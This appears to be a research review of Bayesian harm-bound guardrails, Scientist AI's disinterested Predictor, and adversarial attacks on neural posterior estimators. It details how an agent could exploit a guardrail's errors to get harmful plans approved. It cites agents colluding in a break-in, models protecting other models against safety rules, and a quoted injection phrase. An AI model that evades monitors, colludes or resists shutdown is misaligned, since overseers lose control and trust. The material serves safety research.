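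The cutoff must also be below δ × P(h*), and nobody knows P(h*) without knowing h*. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) introduced the kept set in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. They recommend a cutoff a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true hypothesis, but say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating this prior. They also consider the assumption that the hypotheses include the truth unrealistic in many contexts.

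The true hypothesis could have an extremely small prior. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs and halving the prior for each additional bit of length. A true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, would then have a prior of around 10^−301, and α would have to be smaller still. Cohen and colleagues describe a partial remedy for their imitator, which is to let it watch the demonstrator for a while and then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps a great deal if the early data rule out many rival hypotheses, but very little if most of the rivals make the same predictions as the true one.

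Finally, the posterior must be exact. Proposition 4.5 allows for limited data but makes no allowance for amortization error.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with uncertain payoffs. Each of the ten arms has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average payoff is the number of paying features it has. Individual payoffs vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every payoff.

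The bandit explodes if a payoff exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average payoff expected of the best arm. Choosing an arm whose average equals the limit therefore causes an explosion half the time. The chance is 16% for an arm whose average is one point below the limit and 2.3% for an arm two points below. An explosion ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

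One experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an action when its estimate of the harm probability exceeds a threshold C: the largest-product rule from Proposition 3.3, the cautious maximum from Proposition 4.5, the posterior predictive, and a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true harm probability. With the cheating guardrail, agents almost never died when C was small enough, but they died often at C = 0.1, because risks of up to 10% per step add up over an episode. With the posterior predictive, no agents died at small C. At larger C, they died often and generally earned less than agents with the cheating guardrail.

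The results for the cautious maximum depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it covered few hypotheses, so the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the agent died often. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, early deaths began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both deaths and reward were low, even at larger C. At intermediate α, the cautious maximum performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The largest-product rule was about as conservative as the cautious maximum with a low α, although the rule assumes independent data and the bandit violates that assumption.

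The middle range shows so little benefit because each list has a prior of only 1/1,024. The theorem's guarantee, 1 − α/P(h*), therefore falls to zero once α reaches about 0.001, and higher cutoffs have no guarantee. In the earlier test with random choices, the estimates were too low far less often than the theorem allows, although at high α they were usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5.

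The main experiment put only mild pressure on the guardrails. The agent followed a Boltzmann policy, which made an arm about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with an expected payoff two points lower. This pushes the agent towards danger, since high payoffs cause the explosions. But nobody trained the agent against a guardrail, and its policy could not learn from one episode to the next which actions the guardrail allowed. Because the posteriors were exact, the experiment shows how the rules handle limited data but provides little evidence about an agent that looks for loopholes.

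### What caution costs

A guardrail that blocks everything is safe but useless, and the first of the paper's six open problems is how to limit overcaution. More data may not help. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that patches to a package are harmless, while another makes the same predictions for every patch so far but predicts that the next one will cause an outage. Both gave the past data the same probability, so the data doesn't change their relative weight. If the second hypothesis has 1% of the first's weight and α is 0.005, the guardrail keeps it and blocks the next patch, which prevents the one observation that could refute it.

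The safety condition makes this worse, because the operator has to choose a small α to keep the true hypothesis in the set, and a smaller α admits more hypotheses of this kind. An operator who finds the guardrail too strict will be tempted to raise α, which can remove the guarantee without visible sign.

How much this caution disrupts the work depends on the setting. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who chooses the kind of restaurant for three fussy clients, and a client quits if the choices clearly don't suit them. The imitator has about half a million hypotheses and a cutoff of 10^−14. When the kept hypotheses disagree, it tends to hand the choice back to the travel agent. Over 20 runs, it did so about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit. Caution caused little disruption here because the hypotheses soon made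 different predictions and a human could always supply the answer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar solution for guardrails, in which a mentor demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea for an agent that is itself cautious and has no separate guardrail. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of its hypotheses allow a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and could lose a great deal. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L for ever is enough to bring in the mentor.

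Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while calling on the mentors less and less. They also prove that its own choices never cause an event of a given kind before a mentor has caused one, if L is large enough and a short program can recognise the event. The required L doubles with each additional bit in that program. However, the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve a result that is beyond all its mentors. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

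The later theorem by Bengio and colleagues (2026) is based on a rule that compares harm with and without the output. This rule also reduces overcaution, because a danger that exists either way is not enough on its own to block the output.

### From the exact posterior to a network

If the bound's conditions hold, the agent can exploit only the difference between the exact calculation and what the network computes, so the search argument depends on how closely the network approximates that calculation. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agrees that obtaining the oracle is the hard part.

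*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that more computing power can close this gap, an argument Bengio had made at greater length six months earlier. In principle, larger networks and longer training can bring the training error to zero. The guardrail can also use more computation on a difficult action, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it improves on its network's initial estimate by searching through possible sequences of moves.

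Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error in the network's posterior. Slightly wrong probabilities are the easiest to handle, since developers can measure the typical error and allow a margin for it. Spurious hypotheses, to which the network assigns significant probability without support from the data, mostly make the guardrail too strict. The dangerous errors are missing hypotheses, to which the network assigns a very low probability even though their exact posterior is high.

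A missing hypothesis is hard to notice because the network almost never produces it. Suppose the third hypothesis in the example has an exact posterior of 0.1, but the network gives it 0.0001. There is only about a 10% chance that it will appear in 1,000 samples from the network. Bengio proposes also training the network on hypotheses from a second, more exploratory generator. Once the third hypothesis comes up, a computer can calculate its prior and likelihood, detect that the network's probability is too low, and correct it. He also proposes that the system read everything humans have written about how the world works, so that it would miss only the hypotheses that humans have missed too.

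He also argues that when a single network supplies both the agent's plans and the guardrail's estimates, the agent cannot plan using a hypothesis that the guardrail lacks. An agent that learns from reward could still exploit the guardrail, because it can learn to repeat an action that works without any theory of why the guardrail approves it. A separately trained agent may also know things that the guardrail doesn't.

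The cautious rule requires more of the network than the plain average does, because the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis for each action. If the search misses that hypothesis, the estimate comes out too low. Sampling hypotheses on the assumption that harm occurs makes the search easier. In the example, the third hypothesis accounts for 10% of ordinary samples but 86% of samples drawn on that assumption, if the probabilities are exact. Bengio and colleagues still warn that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the network gives the third hypothesis a posterior of 0.004 instead of 0.1, a guardrail with α = 0.05 drops it, and the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.02.

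In the abstract of his GS AI seminars talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio raises the possibility that the optimisation used to train the estimator creates loopholes biased towards underestimating harm.

The guarantee for all actions at once also fails when the network drops the true hypothesis. The guardrail then allows every action that is dangerous only under that hypothesis, and the agent needs to find just one that benefits it. If the network estimates harm directly, without listing hypotheses, its error can vary between actions, and the agent can again choose the action with the most favourable error.

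## The case that a predictor with no stake in outcomes is safe to rely on

Any trained network will differ from the exact posterior on some actions, and the resulting harm depends partly on the pattern of its errors. Scattered errors might let through an occasional harmful action, whereas a group of errors that all hide the same plan would let through all of it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a group of errors if it never rewards the network for the effects of its answers.

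### Predicting without preferring

Bengio and colleagues write about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that developers never specified and may not be able to detect in a system's answers. They attribute it to how companies train current models. Imitating human text can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on human raters. A guardrail built from such a model might underestimate the harm of an action because the action serves a goal the model has acquired.

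Their alternative, the Predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, would forecast what agents do and what effects actions have, without preferring any outcome. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares this to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that building honesty into an AI would also make it safe.

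Calling the Predictor "honest" means only that its answers depend on the prior, the hypotheses and the data, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because of errors in P_n or amortization error.

The training data also need preparation. Measurements, program outputs and proofs enter as facts, while almost everything else enters as a record that someone said it. If a company states that its product is safe, the dataset records the statement. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the record, and these must always include the claim itself, "the product is safe". The Predictor assigns that claim a probability, so training pushes it to estimate whether claims are true instead of repeating them. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for this preparation but do not supply an algorithm. They also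 specify that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. The argument therefore does not cover LawZero's short-term plan of 2025 to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail, although experiments with such models could provide evidence for the argument.

### Training that ignores what the answers bring about

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The loss, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network must not favour a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out rewarding answers that users like and choosing the version that made the fewest errors after deployment. The second is ruled out because a network that forecasts service outages could score well on that test if its forecasts led operators to cause the outages.

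The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasting them differently from P_n, but not for causing them. Developers may include what happened after deployment as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which swaps futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast can move the chance of going up to anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. To steer the number to +5, a Predictor would forecast "up" whenever it is below 5 and "down" whenever it is above. Swapping up and down turns this into steering towards −5. A Predictor that treats the two futures alike therefore cannot steer to +5 from both sides. It could still steer to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

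The formal requirement applies to the training process because a partly trained network's ordinary errors will almost certainly break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal version for future work. Both versions restrict how developers train the Predictor, but not how anyone trains the agent whose actions the Predictor checks.

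### When the guardrail withholds an output

The designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system reducing people's ability to shut it down. For each candidate output, the guardrail then computes

excess = logit Q(H | context, release) − logit Q(H | context, withhold),

where logit means log-odds and any negative result counts as zero. If the excess reaches a fixed trigger, the system withholds the output.

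Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of an outage as 0.02 without a patch and 0.05 with it. The log-odds are −3.89 and −2.94, so the excess is 0.95, and a guardrail with a trigger of 0.5 blocks the patch. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.00026 gives about the same excess. The rule therefore reacts to relative increases in risk, even when the risk remains very small.

The trigger applies to one output at a time, so the paper adds a second limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. If 100 outputs each add 0.05 to the log-odds of H, each is far below a trigger of 0.5. But if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.13. A deployment could exceed A_safe this way even if its guardrail used P_n itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that someone must check or assume, for each deployment, that the exact posterior would stay within the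 limit. They suggest dividing A_safe among the individual releases as a risk budget.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with withholding everything. The probabilities in this definition come from P_n. Even an exact Bayesian would miss a hazard if the data contained no sign of it, and such a hazard does not make a Predictor dangerous in this sense.

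### The bound

Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. The main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms compare networks that have about the same loss. If all randomly initialised networks were sorted into narrow loss bands, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. Training may raise the dangerous share within a band, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor of increase.

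For example, suppose that in every band at most one randomly initialised network in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. After training, at most one network in a million in any band is dangerous, so the overall share, which is an average over the bands, is also at most one in a million. This holds even though training moves networks to bands with lower loss, because the limit applies in every band. But if training could multiply the dangerous share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

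### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that no single mistake can cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Such harm would probably take many conversations in which the guardrail wrongly approved one reply after another. Suppose it takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, and a given wrong approval occurs in 1% of the networks in a band. If the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio argues more generally in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

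The figure of 10^−20,000 depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, which Bengio and colleagues suppose only for illustration and do not assume in the theorem. If all 10,000 errors had a single cause, such as the network never having learned to recognise gradual manipulation, the share would be 1%.

An appendix uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. Suppose a network can err in 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter for H. If its errors point in a random direction, those 100 account for 1% of the total squared error on average. If the errors are dangerous only when that share reaches 10%, the chance of danger is below 10^−313 by the appendix's formula. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can change a lot without affecting the loss.

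Errors on rare questions fit that description because they barely change the average loss. The paper requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm, but questions about an action like the earlier one with Q = 0.004 can still be rare among them. The network then stays in practically the same band whether or not it makes the error. Many such errors would still need a common cause to all favor one plan, but the loss would do little to prevent that.

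The case for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training. If nothing in training rewards the effects of answers, the optimiser has no direct signal towards dangerous networks. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some property that affects training, such as the size of their gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether such properties predict proxies for danger among networks with similar loss.

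### What the paper proves and what it assumes

The theorem itself is secure, but the safety argument also depends on several premises that the paper supports only informally.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Swapping equally likely futures does not change the answers of P_n | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, provided that C_bad is finite and training reaches no network that initialisation rules out |
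| R_shell is small for the harms that matter | Supported by the rarity argument, but not established for any specific case |
| C_bad is small | Supported by consequence-invariant training |
| The exact posterior would keep a whole deployment within A_safe | Assumed for each deployment |
| The network approaches P_n on the queries it meets in use | Assumed |
| Statements about unobserved facts have their intended meaning | Assumed, with suggestions for tests |

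Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none. The search is also hard at low loss, where it matters most, because random initialisation almost never produces a network with low loss.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell. If Q converges to P_n and the exact posterior would be safe, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit of infinite training. The result gives no guarantee after any finite amount of training.

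### An agent that chooses the queries

The paper excludes adversarial queries, honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor. A guardrail over a separately trained agent can involve all three. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the exclusions for agentic systems and one-off honest mistakes. It also quotes Iulian Serban, LawZero's senior director of research and development, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", a claim that the theorem alone does not support.

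The exclusions matter because, in the rarity argument, the network's errors must happen to favor the same harmful plan. An agent that chooses its proposals could instead build such a plan around whatever errors exist. Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is an inference from how they count errors.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a network wrongly approves each step with probability 1%, independently of the others. A fixed version of the plan gets through with probability 0.01^10, or 10^−20. But suppose the agent knows 500 ways to carry out each step, and the network's errors on these are also independent. The chance that at least one way passes is 99.3% for each step and about 94% for all ten. The agent would need roughly 100 proposals per step to find one that passes. Errors on similar proposals tend to be correlated, so a real agent would usually succeed less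 often than this, but the plan can succeed without any coordination on the network's part.

The theorem would still be true. Its definition of a dangerous Predictor depends on what P_n predicts will happen after deployment, and if P_n predicts that the agent will search, it also predicts the harm. About 94% of networks with this error rate would then be dangerous, so R_shell would be at least about 0.94 instead of 10^−20. Because C_bad also covers the start of training, it cannot be less than 1, so the bound would rule out almost nothing.

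The best reply from the paper is that the Predictor can take the search into account. A query's context may include earlier queries, so after a hundred similar proposals for the same step, an accurate Predictor would treat the next one as a likely attempt to get around the guardrail and raise its harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that if a posterior correctly models a malicious agent in the training data, it also gives that agent's harms a high probability.

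This would work well against an agent that keeps retrying during deployment. It would work less well against an agent that searched during training, because that agent's proposals can pass at the first attempt and leave no suspicious history. It also requires Q to be accurate in contexts that contain such a history, and the paper makes the history optional.

Bengio and colleagues expect the data preparation to give partial protection against a related attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. If a script contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the data preparation turns them into a record that the script contains those words, so the Predictor has no instruction to follow. This does not correct the estimate for an action whose harm the network misjudges, though a slower prediction that averages over several explanations may correct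 some of those errors. Developers could also replace a separately trained agent with explicit planning code that people can audit, but the paper allows that code to call on an untrusted agentic model.

The argument addresses one serious danger, that a guardrail might deliberately help the agent. Lu and Bengio report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. They also mention evidence that models break safety rules to protect other models. A guardrail with similar tendencies could deliberately approve harmful actions. If the paper's premises hold, a Predictor with no stake in outcomes is very unlikely to do this, and the agent has to find the Predictor's unintentional errors without its help.

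### A margin on average and a margin everywhere

Claim 4.18 of the paper supports using a safety margin to guard against accidental errors. If the network's estimate lies within δ of P_n with probability greater than 1 − β, then with at least that probability, an estimate more than δ below the threshold means that P_n is below the threshold too. The probability is over a distribution of queries, so up to a share β of them may have larger errors.

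In this example, the rejection threshold C is 0.01, δ is 0.004 and β is 0.001, so the guardrail approves an action only if the estimate is below 0.006. The deployment consists of 10,000 equally likely queries. P_n is close to zero for 9,980 of them and 0.20 for the other 20. The network returns 0.004 for 8 of the dangerous queries and is within 0.004 of P_n on all the rest. Only 0.08% of the estimates are off by more than δ, which is less than β (0.1%), so the condition holds. Yet the guardrail approves 8 of the 20 dangerous actions, or 40%, even if nobody is searching for errors. An agent that has learned to propose those 8 gets all of them approved.

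If the margin held everywhere, the network would return at least 0.196 for all 20, and the guardrail would block whichever one the agent chose. The exact bound for the cautious maximum has this property as long as the true hypothesis stays in the kept set.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns averages. Assuming that Q converges to P_n over deployment queries, they prove that cases where the network is confident and P_n is not become vanishingly rare with enough training. They add that any network with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries.

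The distribution in this assumption is the one that occurs in deployment, so it already includes whatever an agent asks. The assumption therefore requires the network to be accurate even on queries that an agent selects to exploit its errors, but whether the network is accurate on those queries is the question at issue. The assumption also keeps the distribution fixed while the network improves, whereas an agent that adapts to each new version of the network changes the distribution every time.

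A small margin in probability can also be a large one in log-odds, which the guardrail's trigger uses. Suppose P_n puts the probability of harm at 0.0001 if the system withholds an output and 0.004 if it releases it. The excess in log-odds is about 3.7, far above a trigger of 0.5. A network that returned 0.0001 in both cases would be within 0.004 of P_n, but its excess would be zero and the output would go through. The paper limits this problem by raising extremely low probabilities to a fixed minimum before taking log-odds. But with a minimum of 0.0001, δ would have to be about 0.00003 to keep the log-odds error below 0.25 at that level.

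In principle, enough training would produce a margin that holds for every query. The paper limits query length, so there are finitely many queries, and a network that converges on each one eventually has a small error on all of them. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so training can test only a tiny fraction of the queries an agent could choose from.

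## How wrong a neural posterior can be on chosen inputs

In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) searched for data on which networks trained by neural posterior estimation get the posterior badly wrong. The study involves no agents or harm estimates, and its networks infer the parameters of scientific simulators, such as the infection rate in an epidemic. But they are amortized estimators with the usual training loss, and for several of the simulators a slower method can compute the posterior almost exactly. The amortization error can therefore be measured, which would not be possible for a guardrail whose hypotheses are programs of unrestricted length.

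### Searching for the worst small change

The attacker starts with an observation x, for which the network outputs the distribution q(θ | x) over the parameters θ. The attacker then adds a small change δ to the data, chosen to maximise

KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ε is a cap. To find δ, Gloeckler and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. At each step, the method works out from the network's weights how to adjust every number in the data to increase the divergence, makes a small adjustment, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the cap. They ran 200 such steps per observation and kept every value within the range that occurs in the test data.

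Gloeckler and colleagues tried this on six benchmark tasks. The simplest is a linear Gaussian model, in which each of ten unknown numbers is multiplied by a constant and observed with noise. The others simulate predators and prey, an epidemic, an epidemic on a 30 × 30 grid, the voltage of a neuron, and images of handwritten digits. They chose tasks with many data values because these might be easier to attack. They trained each network on 100,000 simulations and attacked it on 10,000 observations that were not used in training. As a control, they made random changes of the same length.

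The caps ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. Each cap applies to an observation as a whole, so the change to each value can be small. In the digit task, a cap of one standard deviation allows a change of length 0.25 over 784 pixels. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per pixel, less than the simulator's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel.

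Targeted changes shifted the estimates more than random changes did in every task and at every cap. The difference was several orders of magnitude in all tasks except the linear Gaussian one. The larger changes made the networks confident about the wrong parameter values.

The linear Gaussian task is an exception because its exact posterior is almost as sensitive to a random change in the input as to the worst one. A change of length ε can move this posterior by a KL divergence of at most λε²/2, where λ measures how strongly the posterior responds in its most sensitive direction. At the study's noise level, λ is roughly 99, and the value for an average direction is about 88. The best-chosen change therefore moves the exact posterior only about an eighth further than a random one does, and the same holds for a network that has learned the exact posterior. Attacks on most of the networks came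 close to the exact limit when the networks were trained on enough simulations, but could go far beyond it when they were trained on too few. This supports Bengio's claim that more training closes the gap, at least for a problem this simple.

### Whether the posterior moved or only the estimate

Different data should give a different posterior, so a large shift in the estimate isn't necessarily an error. To check whether it was, Gloeckler and colleagues drew parameters from the estimate and ran the simulator with them. If the estimate were right for the altered data, the simulations would resemble that data, but they resembled neither the altered data nor the original.

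For three tasks, they could also compare the estimates with posteriors from Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the digit task, the posterior hardly moved when the data changed, while the network's estimate moved a long way. The predator–prey task gave a similar result. In the epidemic task, the posterior also moved substantially, because the attack had produced data that the simulator can hardly generate, with infections rising again after they had almost reached zero. Part of the shift in the network's estimate was therefore justified. Over 100 pairs of original and altered observations, the networks agreed fairly well with Monte Carlo on the original data and much less well on the altered data.

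Gloeckler and colleagues also trained several types of network on the same epidemic simulator and found that each type was most vulnerable for different parameter values. Some of these values lay where training data were plentiful, so collecting more examples of rare situations would not remove all such errors. (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* that data unlike anything in training are a problem even without an attacker.) More flexible networks were about as vulnerable as simple ones.

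The largest test used a model of a neural circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The model has 31 parameters: eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons, and one parameter for each of seven synapses. The network had to infer them from three voltage recordings of 800 values each. Gloeckler and colleagues ran eight million simulations and trained the network on the 750,000 that were physiologically plausible. On unaltered recordings, simulations from the network's estimate matched the data closely. After an attack, the simulations no longer matched, and the estimates were overconfident. Training on seven times as many simulations as in the benchmark tasks did not prevent this, although the problem was also harder.

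### Making the network less sensitive

The defence that Gloeckler and colleagues propose penalises the network during training for reacting strongly to small changes in the data. For a small change δ, the divergence between the two estimates is approximately

½ δᵀ I δ,

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the estimate responds to the data in each direction. Suppose the data consist of one number and the estimate is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean moves by 1 for each unit change in the data, the Fisher information is 1²/0.1² = 100, and a change of 0.1 causes a divergence of 0.5 nats. If the mean moves by 10 per unit, the same change causes a divergence of 50 nats.

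With many data values, the largest eigenvalue of I gives the response in the worst direction. It is expensive to compute, so the defence uses the trace instead, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues and hence at least as large. The training loss becomes

E( −log q(θ | x) + β × trace(I) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A running average over training steps makes the trace cheaper to estimate. In the digit task, training took under two minutes this way, compared with five hours using the exact largest eigenvalue.

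Gloeckler and colleagues compared the penalty with two standard defences, both of which attack the network repeatedly while it trains. All three greatly reduced the effect of attacks, but at very different costs:

| Method | What it adds to training | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 60 seconds |
| Fisher penalty | A penalty on sensitivity to the data | 250 seconds |
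| Adversarial training | Training on the worst nearby change the attack finds | 770 seconds |
| TRADES | A penalty on the divergence between original and attacked data | 2,790 seconds |

Networks trained with the Fisher penalty tended to be underconfident, so their estimates usually still covered the true parameters under fairly strong attacks. With a very strong penalty, a network returns the prior whatever the data. At intermediate strengths, robustness improved a great deal and accuracy on unaltered data fell only slightly. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same loss but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can mislead them, and nothing in ordinary training favors the more robust one.

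Two measures that take less computation barely helped: averaging the estimates of ten separately trained networks and adding random noise to the training data. The ten networks had different weaknesses, but the attacker could see all of them and search for a change that misled their average. The test did not cover an attacker who knows one network and has to get past another.

### Overconfidence on ordinary data

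Neural posteriors can also be overconfident when nobody has tampered with the data. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues measured this through coverage in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021). For each simulated dataset, they took the smallest set of parameter values to which the network assigned, say, 95% probability, and checked whether it contained the true values. With an exact posterior, the set contains them 95% of the time. If it contains them only 80% of the time, the network is overconfident.

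Hermans and colleagues tested neural posterior estimation and several related methods on seven simulators, ranging from a toy problem to colliding black holes, using about 1,000 to 131,000 training simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations, but a large number did not guarantee safe estimates. The test data came from the same simulators as the training data, so a mismatch between simulator and reality cannot explain the results. The problems had at most three parameters of interest, and they expect similar or worse behaviour with more.

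Overconfidence matters for a guardrail because many harms lie in the tail of a distribution. Suppose an operation crashes a server if the load exceeds a limit. The exact posterior for the load is a normal distribution with its mean two standard deviations below the limit, so the probability of a crash is 2.3%. If the network gets the mean right but makes the distribution half as wide, its estimate is 0.003%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% approves the operation. If the network makes the distribution twice as wide, the estimate is 16% and the guardrail blocks the operation. When the mean is above the limit, overconfidence raises the estimate, so overconfidence mainly hides harms that are possible but unlikely.

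Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer methods that err towards wide distributions, because wrongly excluding a plausible value does more damage than failing to exclude an implausible one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which has a chapter based on their study, keeps this position, treating perfect posteriors as infeasible and avoiding overconfidence as the realistic goal. It also notes that newer generative methods came into use only after the study, so the study provides no evidence about them.

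In these tests, ensembles of five networks consistently had better coverage than a single network, although some were still overconfident. Averaging the networks' estimates widens the result wherever they disagree, which corrects some accidental errors. The attacks on ten networks showed that averaging helps much less against someone who searches for inputs on which the average is wrong.

Coverage is an average over datasets, so good coverage does not mean that each estimate is good. For example, a network that always returns the prior has perfect coverage, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

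### Hypotheses the network never finds

When a generative flow network fails, it probably does so by leaving out a plausible hypothesis altogether, which Bengio considers the most dangerous type of error. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a minimal example. The possible objects form a chain. The network starts at one end and at each object either stops or advances to the next. The two ends have high rewards and the objects between them have low rewards, so a correct network would stop at each end about equally often.

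Suppose the chain has 20 steps and the untrained network stops or advances with equal probability at each step. It then reaches the far end about once in a million attempts. If it trains only on objects it generates itself, it soon learns to favor stopping at the start and reaches the far end even less often. The network can then satisfy its training equation on nearly every path it samples while missing half of the posterior.

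Suppose the two ends stand for hypotheses about a patch, and the patch's probability of harm is 0.001 under the near-end hypothesis and 0.4 under the far-end one. The exact posterior predictive probability of harm is about 0.20, but a guardrail that uses the network would estimate it at 0.001. As with any dropped hypothesis, the agent can exploit this error without fine-tuning its proposals.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* proposes a second network that steers exploration towards regions where the first network's loss is high. Bengio's proposal for a more exploratory generator follows the same idea. Both work only if the explorer reaches the missing hypothesis at least occasionally.

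A network can also generalise from regions it has visited to those it has not. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that such networks tend to generalise when the objects are discrete, as causal graphs are. However, it did not explicitly test networks that train on their own samples, as the network in the chain example does when it goes wrong. It also cautions that its tasks may be far from real ones. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) proves bounds on the error for unvisited objects, but only under strong assumptions. Neither result covers inputs chosen by an adversary.

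### Whether Bayesian averaging defeats attacks

Some research on Bayesian neural networks suggests that Bayesian methods are naturally hard to attack. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights, and a prediction is the average output of many networks drawn from that distribution. An amortized estimator instead has fixed weights and outputs a distribution over hypotheses. But if Bayesian averaging alone defeated attacks, an estimator that closely approximated such an average might share some of the protection.

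In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient attacks fail against Bayesian neural networks of infinite width with unlimited data. They assume that real data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. A network that fits the data perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the slice, so an attacker can increase the loss only by moving off it. For every network that is vulnerable in one such direction, there is another with the same loss and the opposite slope. These slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An earlier paper, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), proposed the idea and reported that two common attacks failed in experiments.

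Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind several such reports, including that one. The attack had computed the average of the individual networks' slopes, when it should have computed the slope of the average prediction. It had also applied one step of the calculation twice, and very large numbers had turned many of the slopes into zeros. These mistakes made the attack too weak. After correcting them, Feng and colleagues measured the accuracy again on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

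| Inference method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

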